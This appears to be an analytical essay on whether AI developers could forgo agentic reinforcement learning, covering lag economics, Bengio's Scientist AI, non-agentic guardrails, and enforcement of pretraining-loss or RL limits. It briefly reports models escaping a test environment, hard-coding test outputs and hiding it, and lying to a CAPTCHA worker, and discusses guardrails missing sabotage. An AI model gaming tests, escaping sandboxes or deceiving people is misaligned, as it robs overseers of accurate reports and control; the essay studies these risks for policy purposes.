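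The simulations also assume that developers have solved alignment and that the transition causes no disruption, and they leave out rivalry between countries. Agent World would be less attractive without the first two assumptions, and rivalry would make restraint harder for any country acting alone.

Automating research with agents improved growth only marginally when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. The huge gains came when they made up more than 90%. If that is right, a tool-only country might not fall far behind at first.

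Sytsma also calculates that, to make up for the output lost through 2045, Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how risk-averse the decision-maker is. A government that took the danger of losing control of AI seriously could easily value safety that highly. A company would find it much harder to do so, because it would lose the sales itself while nearly all the safety benefit went to other people.

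### How far behind is too far?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show that customers will accept some lag. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, but users can run them on their own machines and modify them.

A tool-only developer would also have to offer something in return. Suppose a customer values its advantages, such as greater trust or a lower price, as much as *d* points on a capability index. If the frontier improves by *v* points a year, the longest lag this customer will accept is

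$$\ell^{*}=\frac{d}{v}.$$

The gap in points is what matters to the customer. An advantage worth 7 points makes up for a six-month lag when the frontier gains 14 points a year, but only a three-month lag when it gains 29.

Seven points is about a third of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. So if long-horizon agentic RL accounted for no more than a third of that gap, a tool-only developer would be at most about three months behind at the faster pace. The lag could be longer, because RL has probably become more valuable since o3. Open-weight developers may also use agentic RL, so their models are evidence of what customers tolerate, but they don't show that a tool-only developer could keep up as well as open-weight developers do.

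How much a lag matters also depends on the work. A firm that needs routine translations may already have a good enough model, so it would gain little from a newer one. A trading firm or a team defending a network has opponents who may be using the newest model, so even a short lag can put them at a serious disadvantage.

Some customers may prefer a tool because of liability. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Suppose an agent saves $200 of staff time per task, but a serious error costs $1 million. The expected loss cancels the saving if the agent raises the chance of such an error by one in 5,000. Where the law requires a professional to check and sign the work, customers who use an agent also have to wait for that person, which removes much of the deployment tax.

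A rival can also serve these customers by selling a model trained with agentic RL purely as an adviser. Customers whose only requirement is that a person approve every action would choose whichever model gives better advice. To recover the training tax, the tool-only developer needs customers who believe that agentic RL makes the advice itself less trustworthy. These might include laboratories that use AI to check other AI systems, since a checker with hidden aims could do great damage.

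### When the lag starts to grow

A steady lag may be survivable, but one that keeps growing eventually won't be. It could grow if agents speed up AI research itself. Suppose rivals with agents do research at speed *a* and the tool-only developer does it at speed *b*. For every year of progress at the frontier, the lag grows by

$$\frac{a}{b}-1\ \text{years}.$$

If tools make research 1.2 times as fast and agents make it 1.5 times as fast, a tool-only developer falls another three months behind each year. One that starts three months behind is nine months behind after two years. If agents made research three times as fast, the lag would grow by eighteen months a year, and hardly any advantage in trust or price could offset that for long.

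How fast this is happening is uncertain. Denain told Lambert that what OpenAI and Anthropic have published isn't strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration is imminent. He added that the companies can track internal measures, such as compute savings found by the pretraining team, that might reveal an acceleration earlier.

Rules about how laboratories use their models could reduce this disadvantage. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that for a period after training a new model, developers should not build stronger AI with internal models that can advance the frontier. This would still allow agentic training but delay one of its main benefits to the laboratory. However, a wait of a few days or weeks per model would only slightly slow the growth of the tool-only developer's lag.

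### Scientist AI as a bet on a small tax

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, believes AI can be extremely useful without being an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part, a world model, generates theories that explain the available data, and the other answers questions by working out how probable each answer is, given those theories. They foresee the system helping human scientists, checking the actions of agents, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

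They argue that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, so scientific discovery doesn't need RL agents. One standard way to do this is to score each possible experiment *e* by how much its result *y* should reduce uncertainty about the true theory θ:

$$I(e)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta\mid y)\big].$$

The leap-year bug has two equally likely explanations. Either the function skips 29 February, or it starts every leap year on the wrong weekday. Testing a date in March gives zero bits of information, because the answer would be wrong under both explanations. Testing a date in January gives one bit, because the answer would be right under the first explanation and wrong under the second. The system recommends the January test, and a person runs it.

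Active learning depends on choosing the most informative data, but a system can calculate which data those are without pursuing any goal in the world. This answers part of Gwern's argument. People would still have to run the experiments, which takes time. The delay hardly matters in a laboratory where each experiment takes a week, but it matters a great deal in software, where an agent could run thousands of tests an hour. Realistic problems also have far too many possible experiments to score one by one, and learning which ones to consider may take the kind of practice that agentic RL provides.

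Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards against hidden agency. The training objective doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. Users can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist, so that an election forecast, for example, isn't an attempt to influence the election. The objective has a single best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect more compute to bring the system closer to that solution, making the system safer and more accurate. If so, the safety tax would not rise just because models got bigger.

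But the Scientist AI proposal rules out more than agentic RL. It also warns against training a model to imitate people, as ordinary pretraining on text does, because the model could pick up human goals such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would therefore have to replace more of the current training recipe, and its safety tax could be larger than the estimates for tool-only AI.

LawZero has a small budget. Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 to build tool-only AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about nine hours, going by its figures for the third quarter of 2026.

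LawZero may not have to match the frontier, because customers could buy its system to use alongside other companies' agents. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a non-agentic AI that watches, judges and blocks other models. Such a guardrail might need less ability than the agent it watches, since it is easier to see that a command would delete a customer's records than to fix the bug the agent was working on. But a guardrail that fell far behind the agent would start to miss subtle sabotage. A safety case doesn't rule this out, because a system can be safe and still too weak to judge a more capable one.

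Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a highly capable AI would remain a tool. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. Among their examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made programs pass tests by returning the expected values directly, and users reported that it hid this. An OpenAI model asked a worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

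These examples come from models that went through RL of some kind, which Bengio and colleagues also want to avoid. The examples support the view that current methods produce agent-like behavior, but they don't show whether a system trained only to explain data would also develop it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about effectiveness in general, a developer could keep its model a tool only by keeping it weak, and the safety tax would be very large.

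### Restraint under an agreement

A developer that gives up agentic RL alone bears the whole training tax while its rivals keep using it. If every leading developer gives it up, none falls behind because of it, and the tax becomes slower progress for everyone, though customers still lose the work that agents would have done for them.

The tax still matters under an agreement, because it is what a company gains by secretly breaking it. That gain is small if agentic RL adds 2 points, but if it adds 20, the company could take most of the market. A large tax therefore makes an agreement more necessary but also harder to maintain.

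Companies have shown some willingness to accept a competitive disadvantage on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI," as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put it in an essay quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But a pause can end once the danger has passed, while a tool-only developer would be at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals built agents.

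### What a limit on pretraining loss would do

The agreement that laboratories discussed most in late 2026 would restrict pretraining rather than agentic training. Pachocki proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example with a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Altman connects the idea to the White House Accord, in which laboratories agreed to set safety standards.

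Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 from there in about five months, and its newest internal model is already between the two. A limit meant to take effect before models reach 0.70 would therefore need to be agreed on quickly.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, values loss as a research tool but sees three problems with using it to set a limit. Loss misses what RL adds, so the limit would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model worse. And a company that can't improve its pretraining would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's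 Loss Curve*, says the likely result is smaller pretrained models with heavier training afterward.

Such a limit would especially hurt a tool-only developer, because it would block passive training, the developer's main way to improve, while rivals continued with agentic RL. The effect could be large, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with almost the same loss.

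In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share some of these concerns but still support the limit. They think existing base models may be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems despite the limit. So they expect that a lasting slowdown would also need restrictions on other kinds of training. In their view, this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, unless it crowds out better ones.

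They also show that a developer could easily manipulate the measure. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing it, yet could still be extremely capable. More subtly, if a developer makes its model assign a probability of *e*<sup>−100</sup> to one token in a thousand, the average loss rises by about 0.1, more than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and possibly train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

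Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that accumulates unused. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods under the limit and apply them all at once when it ended, or a rival could steal them. They would therefore prefer to limit research on those methods too. They note that allowing later training to continue reduces the overhang a little, because developers use some of their progress as they go. But if that training is agentic RL, it also carries the risk Kaplan describes.

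### A limit on agentic RL instead

An agreement could restrict agentic RL and leave passive training unrestricted. Developers would then compete on pretraining, and a tool-only developer would no longer be at a disadvantage. The main difficulty would be checking that everyone complied.

Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that efforts to regulate the most advanced AI largely assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, even as companies turn to other methods. A large pretraining run is hard to hide because it needs many scarce chips working together for a long time. RL consists mostly of a model generating text, so from outside a data center it can look much like serving customers.

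Whether inspectors could find a secret RL run depends on how much compute useful RL takes:

| | Agentic RL adds little | Agentic RL adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Agentic RL is cheap** | Inspectors would probably miss a violation, but companies have little reason to commit one | Companies have a strong reason to cheat and a good chance of getting away with it |
| **Agentic RL is expensive** | Companies have almost no reason to cheat | Companies have a strong reason to cheat, but inspectors could find a run large enough to matter |

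Expensive RL therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce. The low estimates of what a model learns per hour of RL, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would help enforcement if they are right. At the rate assumed earlier, a million attempts of a million tokens each, by a model that uses 450 billion parameters per token, take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need almost four months. Inspectors with access to the data center could notice that, though a company with hundreds of thousands of chips might be able to disguise it as ordinary use. If better methods cut the compute a hundredfold, the same chips would finish in little more than a day, too quickly for anyone to notice.

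Enforcement also depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds *c* points, the limit is *L* operations, and inspectors can detect any run above *D*. A company that cheats without getting caught gains at most

$$c\,\log_{10}\frac{D}{L}.$$

If *c* is 5, the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations and inspectors can detect runs above 10<sup>25</sup>, a cheater could gain 5 points undetected. Under a complete ban, with RL starting to help at 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a cheater could gain 20. A ban is thus harder to enforce than a cap, because the first increases in RL take the least compute and are the easiest to hide. But a cap only helps if the amount of agentic RL it allows is safe.

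Inspectors couldn't tell from compute use alone whether a company was running agentic RL or reasoning RL, and the agreement would allow reasoning RL. A company could get around a limit on the number of steps per attempt by cutting a long task into short pieces and rewarding each one separately. It could also describe repeated training on its model's own successes as imitation.

Inspectors could use published loss and capability scores to limit later training. If they knew what score to expect from a base model with a given loss, they could attribute anything above it to later training and set a limit on that difference. This would also discourage companies from making their loss look worse, which is the manipulation that worries Larsen and colleagues. A loss that looked worse would lower the expected score, so later training would seem to add more and the company would be closer to the limit.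 But the relation between loss and score has changed too much in recent years for anyone to predict the expected score precisely, and the difference also includes the effect of reasoning RL.

Inspectors would therefore also need to see training records, including how long each attempt ran and when it received its reward. Faisal reports that Kaplan supports embedding outside evaluators in the laboratories to verify such measurements. With that access, evaluators could tell a four-month agentic training run from four months of serving customers, even if both used the same chips.
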